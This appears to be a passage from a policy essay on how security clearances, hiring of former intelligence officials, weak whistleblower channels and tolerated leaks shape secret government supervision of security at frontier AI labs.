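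In American Banker's *Cyber threat sharing faces roadblocks*, GAO specialist Gregory Wilshusen later described getting clearances to the right people in companies as "an ongoing issue". In the survey behind that article, seven out of ten chief information officers at federal agencies thought faster declassification would do the most to improve sharing. This suggests that clearing more people would solve only part of the problem, perhaps the smaller part.

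In 2023 the GAO examined 14 federal agencies and seven other organisations. Thirteen of the 21 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a challenge, and ten named slow sharing, according to MSSP Alert's *GAO warns information sharing needed to defend critical infrastructure from cyber attackers*. The GAO expected these long-standing problems to persist unless officials fixed weaknesses in their plans. Sharing is slow partly because several departments struggle to move information from classified computers to unclassified ones, according to an inspector general's report covered in RegTech Analyst's *US Inspector General highlights persistent barriers in cyber threat info sharing*.

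These findings are counts of complaints and don't measure how many attacks a faster warning would have stopped. Thirteen of the 21 organisations in the 2023 review also cited a lack of money and staff, so secrecy was not the only obstacle. Still, companies and officials have made much the same complaint for more than a decade, and the officials had little reason to exaggerate it.

### Who the security chief answers to

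The lab pays its security chief, but the government can make the chief unemployable in that role by withdrawing the clearance. This is also true of more junior staff. In *Personnel Security Specialist*, OpenAI advertises for someone to manage employees' clearances, offering $126,000 to $175,000 plus shares and asking for active Top Secret eligibility. Anyone who lost that eligibility would probably lose the job too.

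A cleared security chief's loyalties to the lab and to the government are often compatible, since both want to keep spies out. They conflict when the lab wants to put off an expensive repair. The chief can report the delay to the NSA and anger the employer, or keep quiet and risk losing the government's trust. The employer can also put the clearance at risk, because a federal rule requires companies to report a cleared employee's security violations and any sign that the employee poses an insider threat. A manager acting in bad faith could use such a report against a critic.

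If the NSA has also failed to follow up on its own warning, the chief may know about both failures and have the most to lose from exposing either. After *Egan*, the chief can't count on a court to restore a clearance that officials withdrew unfairly.

Officials have used clearances in disputes unrelated to handling secrets. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Trump also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. The company expected this to affect fewer than ten employees, but Krebs resigned within days. A lab that depends on a few cleared people would have a strong reason to discourage any of them from criticising the government.

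A lab could loosen this hold a little by promising cleared staff another job at the same pay if they lose their clearances. The promise would protect their income, but not their careers in security.

### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

Labs are hiring people who are already familiar with classified work. According to Ma, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The hiring figures include everyone hired for counterintelligence work, whatever their background, so they don't show how many came from government.

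Some senior appointees at AI labs came from US intelligence agencies and the FBI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

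The labs have good reasons to want such people. An OpenAI engineer was arrested in October for allegedly planting a listening device in a company conference room, and Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing of applicants with false identities and of pressure on employees. Someone who has spent twenty years catching spies will recognise an approach that a software engineer would miss, and will know whom to call at the FBI. They can also judge how much weight to give a vague government warning.

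But security may not be the only motive. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the labs' rush to hire intelligence veterans to their interest in contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, at a time when the labs' market values looked shaky. A former official who mainly introduces the sales team to buyers does not make a lab safer, unlike one who looks for spies inside it.

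The danger of capture is greatest when officials move to a lab they used to supervise. An NSA official who decides which models count as covered frontier models has a reason to be lenient if they hope to earn several times as much at a lab next year. Federal law bars former officials for life from lobbying the government on specific matters they handled, and bars most former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. It doesn't generally stop them from taking the job or advising the lab behind the scenes.

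There is little evidence so far that this has happened. Nakasone and Luber left the NSA before Executive Order 14409 gave it a formal role in reviewing models, so they had no review decisions to trade. But the officials who make those decisions today can see where their predecessors went. A waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners would address that risk without discouraging labs from hiring counterintelligence staff.

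Constantin reports that Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. People in these jobs may catch a spy, but the same skills would help a lab identify an employee who had complained to a reporter.

### Resigning in public and resigning in silence

Uncleared employees can speak out publicly when they leave. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit that company, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Both could draw on what they knew as employees to explain their concerns, within the limits of any agreement with the company.

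If a security chief with a clearance resigned over a theft that only the NSA had detected, the chief could announce the resignation but could not disclose the theft. The chief could share the evidence only with people authorized to receive it, so the public could not tell whether the resignation was over a scandal or a pay dispute.

| Who the employee can tell | What the route covers | Where it falls short |
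|---|---|---|
| The lab's own security office | Any security concern | The lab may be the problem |
| A federal agency's hotline | Security irregularities in government contracts, programmes and projects | Poorly guarded model weights may not belong to any of these |
| The inspector general of the agency that holds the contract | Illegality, gross mismanagement or danger to the public connected with the contract | A voluntary partnership may have no contract |
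| The congressional intelligence committees, usually through an inspector general | An "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity, from employees of certain agencies' contractors | The NSA's failure to pass on a warning might qualify; a lab's failure to act on one probably wouldn't |

The nondisclosure agreement does not forbid these reports. FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* explains that the current form includes passages reflecting the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. In 2018 Congress also banned reprisals against employees of intelligence contractors who report through the proper channels, but it left enforcement to the executive branch. An employee whose clearance is revoked after a complaint must therefore ask the same branch that revoked it to enforce the ban.

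In *Dialectics of Transparency and Secrecy in the Information Age*, Kampourakis (2018) contrasts this "ineffective legal framework" with American law on corporate fraud, which protects and sometimes pays people who report it. Lab security falls between the two, because California's SB 53 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general but can't authorise them to hand over classified evidence.

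Congress could close most of these gaps without making anything public. It could let any cleared lab employee take evidence of a theft or an ignored warning to an inspector general and the intelligence committees, even if the lab has no contract. It could also let an independent panel reverse retaliatory clearance decisions, since *Egan* leaves room for Congress to authorize such review.

### Do leaks fill the gap?

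Employees who find the official routes useless sometimes go to the press. They can go to prison for it, but the government has seldom prosecuted them. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for media leaks in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, most of them under President Obama.

Few leakers are prosecuted, and the usual explanation is that they are hard to catch and that a trial might reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks senior officials also benefit from some leaking. They like to plant stories anonymously, and readers would dismiss these as propaganda if they knew that every anonymous story had official approval, so real leaks keep the planted stories believable. Much of what reaches the press falls between the two and comes from officials with vague permission to talk. Pozen calls these disclosures "pleaks". Tolerating leaks also makes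 overclassification easier to live with and reassures journalists and members of Congress that they will hear about the worst abuses. Agencies limit leaking mostly through informal punishments.

On this account, leaks could be a rough check on secret supervision, because they raise *q*, the chance of exposure in the earlier calculation. Anonymous sources revealed the intrusion at OpenAI and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, although neither case depended on classified evidence.

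But if Pozen is right, officials tolerate leaks largely because leaks serve the people in charge. Those people have little reason to leak a failure that embarrasses both the lab and the NSA. An official might more readily leak a lab's lapse during a contract dispute, when the leak would help the government win.

Junior people also run much greater risks than senior ones. In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave a news site a classified report on Russian attempts to hack an election software supplier and local election officials. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. A lab employee with an intelligence report about a foreign attack would be in an uncomfortably similar position, and would probably be easier to catch if only five people had read the report.

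A leaker may also expose a source by accident, because engineers and reporters, unlike someone who writes a tear-line, don't know which details to leave out.

Relying on leaks to expose failures at labs and agencies would also lead them to tell fewer people about each threat, and the first people they left out might be the engineers who could fix it.
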